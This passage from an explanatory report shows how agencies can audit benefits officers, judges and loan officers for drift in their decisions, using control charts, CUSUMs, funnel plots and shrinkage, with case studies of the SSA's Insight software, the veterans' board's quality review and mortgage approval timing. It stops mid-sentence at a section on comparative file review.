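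A control chart plots each month's rate between two limits, usually three standard errors from the normal rate:

*upper limit = p + 3 × SE = 40 + 10.4 = 50.4 percent*

*lower limit = p − 3 × SE = 40 − 10.4 = 29.6 percent*

A rate outside the limits raises a flag. For an officer who hasn't changed, the chance of this is 0.00135 on each side, or 0.0027 in total. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that such a chart therefore gives one false alarm in about 370 observations (1/0.0027). For one officer with monthly figures, that is one false alarm about every 31 years.

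The drawback is slow detection. If Officer B now approves 46 percent in the long run, her standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or 3.52 points. The upper limit is 4.4 points above her new rate, or 1.25 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, she would cross it in about 10.6 percent of months, so the agency should expect to wait over nine months on average for a flag.

The chart is slow because it treats each month separately. Five months in a row at around 46 percent would be very unlikely for a steady officer, but no single month would cross the limit.

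### Adding up small differences

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one month to the next:

*zₜ = (xₜ − p) / SE*

*Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)*

Here xₜ is the approval rate in month t, and zₜ is its distance from the normal rate p in standard errors. Cₜ is the running total, which starts at zero and can't go below it. Subtracting the allowance k each month keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. The chart signals when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h, and the total then resets to zero. A second chart, with the sign of zₜ reversed, detects falls.

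Here is how Officer B's first five months might look with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5:

| Month | Approval rate | zₜ | Running total Cₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1.73 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.15 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.60 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 45% | 1.44 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 47% | 2.02 | 6.4 |

The CUSUM signals in month five, though no single month crossed the control chart's limit of 50.4 percent. That timing is typical for a 6-point rise. The rise is 1.73 standard errors, so the CUSUM total grows by an average of 1.73 − 0.5 = 1.23 a month. Dividing the signal threshold of 5 by 1.23 gives a little over four months, and a standard approximation that allows for the monthly steps gives 4.7.

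The best allowance is half the shift the audit is meant to find, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. The common default of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard error, or about 3.5 points here. An agency that cared only about 6-point shifts would set the allowance at 0.87. With a threshold of about 3, its false alarms would be as rare as under the default, and the average wait would fall by about two weeks, to 4.2 months.

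Designers judge such charts by their average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long for a steady officer and short for one who has changed. With the default settings, a pair of CUSUM charts raises a false alarm about once every 465 months, compared with once every 370 for the control chart. The CUSUM charts also detect a moderate, lasting shift sooner, but the control chart is quicker to catch a sudden large jump, so it makes sense to run both.

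However, a CUSUM adds up any lasting shift in an officer's approval rate, including one caused by a change in cases that the model has missed. If unrecorded facts raise an officer's proper approval rate by 2 percentage points, the CUSUM will flag her after about 28 months on average, while the control chart would take more than ten years.

### How many flags are true

With 1,000 officers under watch, rare false alarms become routine. Suppose 10 of them have drifted to 46 percent and the other 990 are steady. In an average month, the control chart produces:

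- true flags: 10 × 0.106 = 1.06
- false flags: 990 × 0.0027 = 2.67
- share of flags that are true: 1.06 / (1.06 + 2.67) = 28 percent

Moving the limits doesn't help much:

| Limits | True flags a month | False flags a month | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 4.0 | 45 | 8% |
| 3 standard errors | 1.1 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 4 standard errors | 0.13 | 0.06 | 67% |

An agency would need a threshold of roughly four standard errors to keep the chance of any false flag among 1,000 officers in a month at or below 5 percent. Most flags would then be correct, but the average drifting officer would go unnoticed for more than six years.

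The CUSUM does better than the control chart. In the six months after the 10 officers drift, it would flag eight or nine of them and raise about 13 false alarms, so about 40 percent of its flags would be correct. The control chart would flag about five of the 10 and raise 16 false alarms.

The share of flags that are correct depends more on how common drift is than on the choice of chart. If 100 officers had drifted instead of 10, about 81 percent of the control chart's flags would be correct, compared with 4 percent if only one had. An agency doesn't know in advance how many officers have drifted, so it can't tell from the chart alone how far to trust a flag.

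The agency can, however, wait for fresh data. Suppose it pools the next three months of claims for each officer flagged by the control chart. That gives 600 claims per officer, with a standard error of 2 points. The agency keeps the flag only if the officer's new rate is at least 2 standard errors from normal in the same direction as before, which for a rise means 44 percent or more. About 84 percent of the drifting officers would stay flagged, but only about 2 percent of the steady ones would. More than nine in ten of the remaining flags would be true, but the check would add a three-month delay.

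The second test works because flags caused by chance don't usually recur, but flags caused by a difference in cases do. If unrecorded facts shift each officer's proper approval rate up or down, typically by 2 points, the control chart's false flags rise from 2.7 a month to about 9, and many of them will recur in the second test. More data of the same kind won't show that these flags are false, so a person has to read the files.

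### Officers with few cases

An officer who decides only 20 claims a month has a standard error of 11 points, which puts her control limits at 7 and 73 percent. She could nearly double her approval rate without crossing the upper limit. A chart with the same limits for everyone would instead mostly flag people with few cases, because their rates vary most.

A funnel plot deals with this by showing each person's or office's rate against the number of cases. In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended it for comparing hospitals and similar bodies. The limits form a funnel around the target that narrows as the number of cases grows. In the example, they run from 7 to 73 percent for 20 claims, 30 to 50 percent for 200, and 37 to 43 percent for an office with 2,000.

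The funnel can flag nearly every large office, because its limits are narrow at high volumes and offices differ a little in ways that no adjustment captures. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes how Spiegelhalter, in work on NHS trusts, widened the limits to allow for imperfect adjustment, so that the funnel stops narrowing at high volumes. If the remaining differences between offices are typically 3 points, the limits for an office with 2,000 claims widen from 3.3 points either side of 40 percent to 9.6. This removes many false flags, but any real 6-point difference would also go unflagged.

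Another method, shrinkage, pulls an officer's rate towards the normal rate, and pulls harder when she has fewer cases:

*estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × normal rate*

*w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)*

Here w is the weight on the officer's own figures, and τ (tau) is the typical size of real differences between officers. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points and an officer approves 60 percent of her claims in a month. With 20 claims, w is 25 / (25 + 120) = 0.17, and the estimate is 43 percent. With 200 claims, w is 25 / (25 + 12) = 0.68, and the estimate is 54 percent.

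Shrinkage stops managers from reacting to chance variation in small samples, but it also hides real drift in officers with few cases. Pooling several months of these officers' cases, or giving them anchor cases, usually works better.

### What machine learning adds

Control charts and CUSUMs long predate machine learning. Machine learning mainly improves the estimate of what each decision should have been, because it can find combinations of facts that a simple formula would miss.

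Better expected values also make the charts more sensitive. The standard error of 3.46 points is calculated as if every claim had a 40 percent chance of approval. Adjusting for the agency's two kinds of claim, which have chances of 70 and 30 percent, lowers it slightly to 3.24 points. If a stronger model could sort the claims into one group with an 80 percent chance and another with a 10 percent chance, less of the variation in outcomes would be due to chance, and the standard error would fall to 2.45 points. An officer who drifted by 6 points would then cross the control limit in about 29 percent of months instead of 10.6 percent, and just over half of the flags would be true.

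But a model can predict decisions well by using facts that shouldn't affect them. In *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, Chen and Loecher (2025) applied random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to criminal sentences. Details of the crime predicted the length of a sentence, but so did the day's temperature and the results of sports games. If an audit's model included the temperature, the audit would count any harshness on hot days as normal. The analyst therefore has to include only facts that ought to affect the decision, even if this makes the model less accurate.

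Machine learning can also draw on text. The Harris County magistrates relied on details in the paperwork that weren't in the county's database, and a language model could turn such details into data, for instance by recording from a doctor's letter that a claimant cannot hold a pen. Shroff and Vamvourellis used text more simply, standardising prosecutors' free-text bail requests in 39,157 cases to check whether judges agreed with prosecutors more often as a session went on, as tired judges might. They found no sign that judges did.

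A document written by the decision-maker can reveal the decision to the model. In the Israeli parole data, favourable rulings averaged 90 words and unfavourable ones 47, so a model that received the written rulings could guess most outcomes from their length alone. Its expected decisions would then match the actual ones however much a judge had drifted, and the audit would miss the drift. The model should use only documents that other people wrote before the decision, such as the claim form and the medical reports.

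If the agency replaces the language model halfway through the year, the new one may extract different facts from the same letters, which could suddenly change every officer's expected approvals. To prevent this, the agency should also run the new model on the baseline letters and refit the expected decisions before comparing any officer with them.

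## What happened when benefits agencies tried it

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has probably come closer than any other benefits agency to running the audit described so far. Its Appeals Council reviews decisions by the administrative law judges who hear disability appeals. It can remand a case if it finds a serious fault, sending it back to a judge for a new decision. Many Council members knew which mistakes kept recurring, but they had no structured records, and without figures they couldn't persuade the agency to change its policies or training.

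### A decision tree of the rules

The agency came to collect these records partly by accident. In the mid-2000s it planned to replace the Council with a new review board, which would use language software to pick out decisions likely to contain errors. Programmers built electronic forms for the board's reviewers. Then the agency cut back the plan, and the programmers adapted the forms for the Council, which began using them in March 2008. A year later the Council started recording why federal courts sent cases back, and in 2011 it added forms for decisions in the claimant's favour, which claimants seldom appeal.

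The forms follow a decision tree of the agency's own policy. SSA regulations put five questions about an adult's claim in a fixed order:

1. Is the claimant still doing substantial paid work? If so, the judge refuses the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe medical impairment? If not, the judge refuses.
3. Is the impairment as serious as those on an official list? If so, the judge approves.
4. Can the claimant still do a job he or she used to do? If so, the judge refuses.
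5. Can the claimant do any other work, given age, education and experience? If so, the judge refuses, and otherwise approves.

The tree has about 2,000 possible outcomes when all the detailed rules are included, according to Ray and Lubbers. Ray helped to produce most of the tree. The Council used it to check whether judges had considered the right issues in the right order, and did not intend it to decide claims, because many of the steps call for judgement. If a judge finds that a claimant can't do her old job and refuses the claim without considering other work, the judge has skipped the fifth question. A reviewer can record that error without forming a view on the claimant's health.

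A paralegal or lawyer reads each decision under review and answers questions about it on the forms. The forms contain more than 500 questions, but each case needs only some of them. The reference standard is therefore the written rule, divided into parts that can be counted.

### From outliers to focused reviews

Council members worked with mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to search the answers for anomalies that a person should investigate. They used regression, which estimates how strongly one factor is associated with an error when other recorded factors are held constant. They also used clustering, which groups similar records and can reveal combinations nobody thought to look for.

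One useful display was the heat map, a grid in which colour marks high and low values. It could have a row for each judge and a column for each type of error. A single dark square would mean that one judge keeps making that error and may need training. If a whole column is dark, nearly every judge makes the error, so the policy itself is probably unclear. A developer of the maps described both uses in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony that mainly concerns another agency.

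An anomaly could lead to what the SSA calls a focused review:

1. A board of senior executives, including the chief judge, chooses which anomalies to examine.
2. A team of lawyers reviews a sample of 60 or more cases that show the anomaly.
3. The lawyers read a smaller number in depth and agree on their findings.
4. They present a report to senior managers, who decide what to do.

A sample of 60 is enough to confirm a large problem. If 18 of 60 randomly chosen cases contain an error, the estimated error rate is 30 percent with a standard error of about 6 points, so the true rate is probably between 18 and 42 percent. A rise from 30 to 36 percent would be too small to detect with a sample of this size.

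A focused review can cover a single judge's work, even though regulations forbid the Council to use a judge's name or office to select cases for correction. The lawyers avoid this restriction because they review cases after the agency has started paying benefits and do not change the outcomes. They may still refer a case for investigation if they suspect fraud.

The Council generally assumed that judges were trying to follow the law but had picked up faulty shortcuts. A judge with hundreds of cases a year has to take some shortcuts, and if nobody points out that one is wrong, the judge grows more comfortable with it. Drift could plausibly begin this way. The Council had identified 170 types of error by 2012, and it wrote short training modules to correct specific ones. It began attaching the modules to an internal website called "How MI Doing?", where judges can also compare their figures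 with those of their office, region and country.

This system covers most of the steps of a drift audit, but it doesn't test for change. The analyses that Ray and Lubbers describe compare judges with their colleagues and with the policy. A judge who has been lenient for 20 years and one who became lenient last spring could look the same in them. The agency could also compare each judge with his or her own past, because it has stored the necessary data since 2008.

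### Whether decisions improved

Ray and Lubbers report these trends:

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council remands, as a share of all its dispositions | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Appeals to court, as a share of dispositions open to appeal | 16.2% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Court remands, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

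The fall in Council remands is encouraging, but there was no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the programme. Ray also helped to run the programme. The Council's remand rate is a weak measure of success because the Council decides what to remand. Each Council employee also handled more requests for review, up from about 100 in fiscal 2011 to 146 in fiscal 2013, and reviewers with less time for each case may find fewer errors.

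Court remands are better evidence because the courts are independent of the agency. The courts' remand rate fell by 12 points between 2010 and 2013 but rose by 10 points the next year. Part of this rebound may come from how the agency calculates the rate. It divides each year's remands by that year's new cases, but many of the remands probably belong to cases filed earlier, so the rate can change just because the number of new cases does.

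Multiplying the two court rows together removes this problem and gives court remands as a share of all the Council dispositions that claimants could have taken to court. That share was 8.0 percent in 2010, 5.1 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014. On this measure, a little under half of the improvement between 2010 and 2013 remained in 2014.

Ray and Lubbers also cite a 2014 report by the agency's inspectors on judges who closed many cases and approved most of them. The inspectors found quality problems in 66 percent of cases for fiscal 2010 and 28 percent for fiscal 2013, and the number of judges with extreme figures had fallen every year since 2009. These findings at least come from outside the Council. But the agency had also restricted some judges' caseloads in the same period, so we can't credit the data analysis with all of the improvement. Judges' allowance rates still differed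 widely in fiscal 2023.

### Insight

Reviewers who fill in forms by hand can cover only some of the decisions. In January 2017 the Council's staff began a pilot of Insight, a program that extracts facts from the text of a judge's decision, such as the claimant's age, the date the disability allegedly began and whether the judge found an impairment severe. It flags possible contradictions within the decision and possible departures from policy, with links to the relevant rules. In a hypothetical example of a contradiction, a judge finds that a claimant has a severe hand injury but doesn't mention her hands when listing what she can still do at work.

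Insight analyses the decision and some case data, but it doesn't search the claimant's file for evidence that the judge overlooked. It can therefore fail to flag a decision that is consistent and complete but wrong about the medical facts.

Analysts at the Appeals Council run the program on decisions that judges have already issued. Writers in the hearing offices, who draft decisions for judges, run it on their drafts so they can correct mistakes before the judge signs.

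The main evidence is an internal study described in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The study covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all of the Council's analysts could use the program. Analysts who used it recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The officials who act on analysts' recommendations returned 12.6 percent of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 percent of non-users'. Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case.

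These differences may exaggerate what Insight contributed. Analysts chose whether to use it and did so 55 to 60 percent of the time, so the more careful analysts may have used it more often. The program also couldn't process dismissals or partly favourable decisions, so the non-users may have handled a different mix of cases. The lower return rate suggests that most of the extra errors were real. But the officials who returned cases used Insight about a quarter of the time, so some may have accepted the same flags as the analysts. The agency could have settled these questions by switching the program on for a random half of the cases.

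A second internal study checked two types of flag and found that more than 86 percent of the flags were correct, so up to about one in seven was a false alarm. This measure, called precision, doesn't count the errors Insight missed. One employee told the inspectors they had found several legal errors in a decision where Insight had flagged none.

The inspectors surveyed 633 employees and heard from 302, of whom 274 had used Insight. About 80 percent of these users considered its flags accurate and 74 percent found them useful, but 71 users commented that flags were inaccurate or needed improvement. The program suited the Council's analysts better than the hearing offices' staff. Among the analysts and their colleagues, 75 users said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower, while in the hearing offices 7 said it made them faster and 16 said slower. One likely reason is that the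 flags appear only after a draft is finished, so the writer has to rewrite part of it.

A more serious weakness was that the agency's policy office had not checked the flags. The Council's staff had developed Insight, and its experts had linked each flag to the relevant policies, so the program probably reflected the Council's understanding of the rules. If that understanding were wrong on some point, the program would encourage writers across the country to make the same mistake, and comparing judges with their colleagues would not reveal it.

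By September 2018 every hearing office had Insight, and the SSA required writers to use it for fully favourable decisions. The SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight and expected it to reduce remands, but did not track whether remands fell. When the inspectors raised this, the SSA answered that Insight could not guarantee a reduction because many other factors affect remands. Those other factors are a good reason to compare similar cases with and without Insight.

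Insight checks single decisions for errors, which is different from detecting drift. A judge can make the same mistake at the same rate for years, or become steadily more lenient while issuing decisions that contain no contradictions. But the agency could count each judge's flags every month and plot them on the control charts and CUSUMs described earlier. It would have to count the flags on first drafts, since writers correct some errors before a decision goes out, and separate the writers' mistakes from the judges'. It would also have to rerun old decisions through the software whenever programmers changed a flag.

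### What the SSA has added since

The Social Security Administration's inventory of its AI systems from about the beginning of 2024 includes Insight and machine-learning models that pick out disability decisions likely to be wrong and send them for quality review. The models cover denials, as well as approvals on which the agency has not yet started paying benefits.

This targeting should find more errors per hour of review than a random sample would. But it can't show whether errors are becoming more common. If reviewers find mistakes in 30 percent of targeted cases one year and 40 percent the next, decisions may have got worse, or the model may have got better at finding bad ones. The agency still needs a random sample to tell which happened.

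Another model in the inventory identifies cases that judges are likely to approve and refers them to judges or senior staff for priority handling. This helps claimants who have waited a long time, but it can change the mix of cases a judge decides, so an auditor needs a record of which cases the model referred.

In late 2026 the Social Security Administration is still expanding its use of AI. Its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, whose title uses the federal government's new name for AI, describes a strategy for further growth and links to a public inventory of systems, but the inventory doesn't show whether they work. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, senators asked what metrics the agency uses to judge Insight and under what circumstances it would stop using it. The inspectors' figures are more than seven years old, so they don't establish how the agency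 judges Insight today.

### A randomised test at the veterans' board

Another American agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, had the comparison group that the SSA lacked. The Board hears appeals from veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has refused them benefits, mostly for disability. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure the accuracy of its decisions and reduce the number that the court sent back.

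The programme worked on draft decisions:

1. The Board selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' drafts at random.
2. An experienced team of staff lawyers checked each selected draft for legal errors.
3. If they found one, they sent the judge a memo recommending a correction.
4. The judge then issued the decision, with or without the change.

The Board selected decisions for review at random to get a fair sample, which also created an experiment. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions differed only by chance before the review, so any later difference in how often veterans appealed, or how often the court sent cases back, would measure the review's effect. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found no appreciable effect on either rate. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the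 result.

During these years the Board told Congress and the public that between 91 and 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. This figure helps explain why the review had so little effect. If the lawyers check 1,000 drafts and pass 94 percent, they write memos about 60 of them, and the other 940 go out unchanged. The review could reduce remands only if those 60 included a good share of the decisions that the court would have sent back.

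The lawyers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers on the website of SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute. When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of them.

The three-quarters figure doesn't on its own disprove the accuracy rate, because veterans appeal only a minority of decisions, presumably those with the most obvious faults. The Board has more recently put the share that go unappealed at over 92 percent. If 8 decisions in 100 go to court and the court sends 6 back, then 94 are never sent back, which happens to match the accuracy rate for 2018. But this would support the Board only if every unappealed decision were sound, and some veterans probably give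 up because an appeal takes years. The one-sixth figure is stronger evidence against the Board, because the lawyers and the court were judging the same decisions.

The difference came mainly from what counted as an error. GAO explains that the Board's reviewers look for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for judges' discretion. The court also sends cases back when a judge has not adequately explained a finding, which accounted for about three-quarters of the remand reasons in the Board's data from 2019 to 2022. Whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable, so the reviewers' standard excluded most of what the court objected to. The definition of an error can change an accuracy rate substantially. In 2002, GAO calculated that leaving out errors of format would raise the Board's rate from 87 to 92 percent.

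The Board objects that court remands are a poor measure of its judges. Most of them come from agreements between the veteran's lawyer and the VA's lawyers, without a ruling by a court judge, and the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. The objection is partly right, because a remand doesn't mean the veteran should have won. But court officials told GAO that in these agreements the VA generally accepts that it made an error or that the case needs more information. A veteran whose case has to be decided again because of a poor explanation also loses time, even if the outcome stays the same.

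The programme's two goals also conflicted. Recording an error gave the lawyers a chance to improve a decision, but lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that this conflict probably made the review ineffective by design. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by the same team, argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

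David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the quality review office. He said in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) that his best lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". He is not a neutral source, because he is a former manager with a rival plan for the office, but the experimental result doesn't depend on his account.

The reported accuracy rate also seems not to have reflected the pressure on the judges. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62 percent, and still reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent. One judge told the researchers that he had to sign decisions he would once have refused to sign. The Board may have become far more efficient without losing quality, but the accuracy rate can't show that, because it missed most of the court's objections.

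The Board used lawyers instead of software, but an agency that wants to audit for drift can still learn from this result. A program that learns from reviewers' verdicts will also learn to pass whatever the reviewers pass. The agency should compare a sample of unflagged decisions with an independent standard, such as the judgement of outside lawyers. It should also keep the people who look for errors separate from those who report the accuracy rate.

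### What GAO found later

In a 2023 review, GAO found that the Board still had these problems and some new, basic ones. For appeals under its newer procedure, the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent in fiscal 2022, based on errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts. Over the four years to 2022, the court partly or fully remanded more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it.

One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. It also supplied two versions of another dataset, one showing 208 errors in fiscal 2020 and the other 199, and its staff could not explain the difference. Judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and the Board did not record whether the judges corrected the errors.

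It had also missed a change that a drift audit should investigate. In fiscal 2020 and 2021, about 20 percent of the errors reviewers found involved issues the Board had no authority to decide. In fiscal 2022 the share fell to 4 percent, and officials did not know why. Judges may have learned the rule, the cases may have changed, or the reviewers may have stopped recording the error. Giving reviewers some drafts they had already reviewed, as anchor cases, would have helped test the last possibility.

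The Board has since fixed part of this. In December 2024 it adopted written procedures that require a second official to certify the calculation, and it now calls the result a "quality assurance rate". Judges have 10 days to say whether they will correct an error, and officials told GAO that most agree to do so. Because this records only what judges say they will do, the Board would still need to check the issued decisions. The Board also says it has begun sending remanded cases back to the judge who signed the original decision and giving judges monthly reports of their own remands. That should provide some of the feedback the SSA's judges used to lack.

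Both agencies are American, and their judges have legal independence that most benefits officers lack. In an ordinary benefits office, a manager can usually order an officer to correct a mistake, so reviewing drafts might achieve more there than it did at the Board. The Swiss studies of disability assessors described earlier can't settle this, because they didn't test a routine audit of officials' decisions.

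The Board also cites independence as its reason for rejecting one of GAO's four recommendations, that it study how to evaluate whether its judges decide consistently. GAO pointed to the SSA's heat maps as a model and said the results could guide training without forcing judges to agree. The Board replied that judges must be free from pressure and that decisions on different facts ought to vary. In March 2025 it still disagreed, but said it would keep trying to improve how it analyses trends in its decisions. The Board may know how many of its drafts contain an undebatable error, but without such a study it has no systematic way to find a judge who has begun to treat similar veterans differently.

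## What lending and hiring records show

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American lenders to report what happened to most mortgage applications. The confidential version of these reports gives the date of each application and the date the lender denied it or the loan closed. Since 2018 it has also included an anonymous code for the loan officer.

### The end of the month

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, used these dates to track applications and closings within the month. Applications arrived at an even rate, and Black applicants' share of them stayed at about 7 percent. Closings were concentrated at the end of the month, though the paper's figures differ on how much. It reports that about half of all new loans closed in the last week, but its daily volumes imply a share nearer 30 percent. Those volumes rise from 15 percent above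 the first day's level a week before the end of the month to 80 percent above it on the last day.

Between 2018 and 2022, the gap between white and Black applicants' approval rates also narrowed over the month, from an average of about 15 percentage points in the first seven days to about 8 on the last day. Some of this gap reflects differences in the applications, so the researchers adjusted for credit score, income, debt, loan size relative to the home's value, county and lender. They also adjusted for the recommendation of the lender's automated underwriting system, which assesses the risk of each application. The remaining unexplained gap was 2.4 points in the first week, about 1.6 in the middle weeks and zero in the last.

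A monthly average hides the change. If a lender makes 20 percent of its decisions in the first week, 50 percent in the middle weeks and 30 percent in the last, its average gap is:

*0.20 × 2.4 + 0.50 × 1.6 + 0.30 × 0 = 1.3 points*

An auditor with monthly figures would record a small, constant bias of about 1.3 points in January, February and March. Strictly speaking, this isn't drift, because officers return to the same starting point every month. But an applicant's chances may still depend on the day of the month, which monthly figures can't show.

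Weekly figures can make an officer appear to drift when only the point in the month has changed. Adjusted approval rates rose over the month by about 2.4 points for white applicants and 4.8 for Black applicants, so a program that compared the first week of May with the last week of June could wrongly flag an officer. It should compare the last week of one month with the last week of another.

Another problem with the study is that its records show when each loan closed, usually a few days after approval, but not when the lender approved it. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applications and spreads the 20 denials evenly over four weeks. If 20 loans close each week, the approval rate is 80 percent every week. But if five borrowers close in the last week instead of the first, the rate appears to rise from 75 percent in the first week to 83 percent in the last, even though the lender's decisions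 are the same.

The gap would therefore narrow if Black borrowers tended to close later in the month than white borrowers. Giacoletti and colleagues looked for a financial reason for Black borrowers to do so. Closing late typically saves a borrower about $460 in upfront interest. Borrowers with more to save did close later, but Black borrowers didn't respond more strongly than others. The gap also narrowed by 2.1 points for people refinancing a home they already owned, who had no move to time. The researchers estimate that the borrowers' side of the process explains less than half of the narrowing.

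But a closing can be delayed without the borrower wanting it. In a national survey that the paper also analyses, Black borrowers were 7 percentage points more likely to report a delayed closing, even after adjustment for their finances. Tests of what borrowers prefer don't rule out unwanted delays as an explanation. A bank that audits its own officers can avoid the problem by recording the date of each approval.

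### Two readings of one pattern

The same three researchers, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, first explained the pattern as discrimination in *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* (2021). They reasoned that loan officers have monthly volume targets and can't be as selective when the deadline approaches. If the applicants are the same all month, the part of the approval gap that disappears by month-end must come from the officers' discretion. On this reading, discretion explained at least half of the gap. The researchers calculated that lenders would have approved about 1.4 million more applications from Black applicants between 1994 and 2018 if every day had been like the last day of the month.

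The 2026 version supersedes that paper and puts more weight on effort. Black borrowers in the survey were more likely to have had to correct errors in their credit records, refile paperwork or get a second appraisal. Officers can help with such problems, but this takes time, and they have the most reason to spend that time when they are close to a target. One sample contract in the paper sets a target of at least three loans or $600,000 of lending a month. The narrowing was 0.5 to 1 point larger for officers whose lending the previous month was in the bottom half at their firm. It was also about 1 point larger at lenders that were more likely to lose their weakest performers.

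This evidence links the pattern to officers' incentives, though officers under pressure may also hurry closings into the current month, which would again be a change in timing. The effort explanation doesn't rule out discrimination. An officer who chases missing documents for white applicants all month but for Black applicants only near the deadline is treating the two groups differently.

The two readings call for different audit checks. If officers are choosy early in the month, a reviewer should read the early denials and ask whether the reasons are sound. If officers are saving their effort for the deadline, the reasons may look sound because the documents really were missing. The reviewer then needs a record of calls, emails and requests for documents to find out which applicants the officers helped.

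Individual officers matter a good deal in these records. Differences in applications and local conditions explained 29 percent of the variation in decisions. Adding the lender's identity raised this to 34 percent, while adding the officer's identity instead raised it to 39 percent. Some of the difference between officers is probably due to luck or unrecorded differences in their cases, but an audit that compares only lenders would miss much of the variation.

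### When the last decision affects the next one

A loan officer's decision can also depend on the file that happened to come before. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied this with data from an earlier experiment in India. Working loan officers, with an average of ten years in banking, each reviewed six old applications per session in random order. The experimenters knew which loans had performed well. They told the officers that their decisions would affect only their pay for the session, and randomly assigned them to one of three pay schemes:

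| Scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 |
| Stronger | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees |
| Strongest | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 |

Under flat pay, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file if they had just approved the previous one. Among moderate officers, who approved between 30 and 70 percent of files in their other sessions, the difference was 23 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that this effect reversed about 9 percent of the moderate officers' decisions. Stronger incentives for accuracy reduced the effect to about 5 points for moderate officers and to almost nothing for officers overall. Across all three pay schemes, officers were 7.5 points less likely to approve a file after two approvals than after two rejections.

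The most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely. An officer who has just approved two applications may expect a bad one next and read it less generously. The officer may also be comparing it with the good application before it, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a loan was slightly more likely to be bad if the one before it was good. But officers distinguished the loans poorly, approving 78 percent of good ones and 62 percent of bad ones, so this pattern would produce a difference of only about half a point, far less than 8. The result also held when the researchers controlled for whether the current loan was good.

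An audit of approval rates would miss this habit and might even make the officer look unusually steady. Suppose she decides 200 cases a month, approves 40 percent, and is 8 points less likely to approve a case after an approval than after a rejection. Her highs and lows then partly cancel out, which lowers the standard error of her monthly approval rate from about 3.5 points to 3.2. To find the habit, the program has to compare her approval rate after approvals with her rate after rejections. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points with one month of cases and 2 points with a year's, so a year of data should be enough. The test works only if cases reach her in random order, since consecutive applications from the same employer or district may resemble each other.

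### Overrides of a credit score

Many lenders score applications and set a cutoff, but let officers depart from it. Approving an applicant who scores below the cutoff is called a low-side override, and rejecting one who scores above it is called a high-side override. Banks that monitor overrides usually ask the officer to choose a reason, such as large savings, from a list, and then count overrides by officer, branch and reason.

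Suppose an officer receives 300 applications below the cutoff each quarter and normally approves 30 of them, or 10 percent. In the latest quarter she approves 54, or 18 percent. The standard error of her usual rate is about 1.7 points, so the rise is more than four standard errors and would cross the limits of a control chart. If most of the new approvals have the same reason code, the reviewer can start with those. The bank may have told its staff to keep long-standing customers, or the officer may have begun to use the code for anyone she likes.

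An audit can next check whether the overrides improve on the score. Suppose the scores predict that 12 percent of 300 borrowers approved below the cutoff will default. If only 7 percent do, the officers are probably picking out the safer ones, using information that the score lacks. If 12 percent do, their judgement has added nothing. High-side overrides, where officers reject applicants who scored above the cutoff, are harder to assess because no one can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. This is known as the selective labels problem.

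An audit should also break down the share of overrides by group. An officer can approve as many applicants below the cutoff as her colleagues do, but give nearly all of those approvals to white applicants. The unexplained 2.4-point gap in the first week of the month is close to such a measure because it remains after adjusting for the underwriting system's recommendation. Counting overrides would still miss an officer who changes the inputs until the score clears the cutoff.

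### Comparing matched files

US bank examiners have a method for checking what the figures leave out. They call it comparative file review, and it appears in the regulators' shared manual, the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* of the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA. It works roughly like this:

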